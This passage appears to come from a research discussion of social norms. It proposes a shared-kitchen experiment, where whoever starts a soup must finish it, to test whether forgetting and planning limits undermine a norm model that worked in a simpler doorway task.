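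The doorway task requires little memory or foresight, which gives the norm model an advantage. Researchers should also run the same comparison in a shared kitchen, where people have to remember what is in each pot and plan several steps ahead. The rule might be that whoever starts a soup finishes it, and the researchers could vary how long ago each person started theirs. If people abandoned old soups much more often than recent ones, and a memory test taken beforehand predicted who would do so, a norm model that ignores forgetting would fail even among people who accepted the rule.
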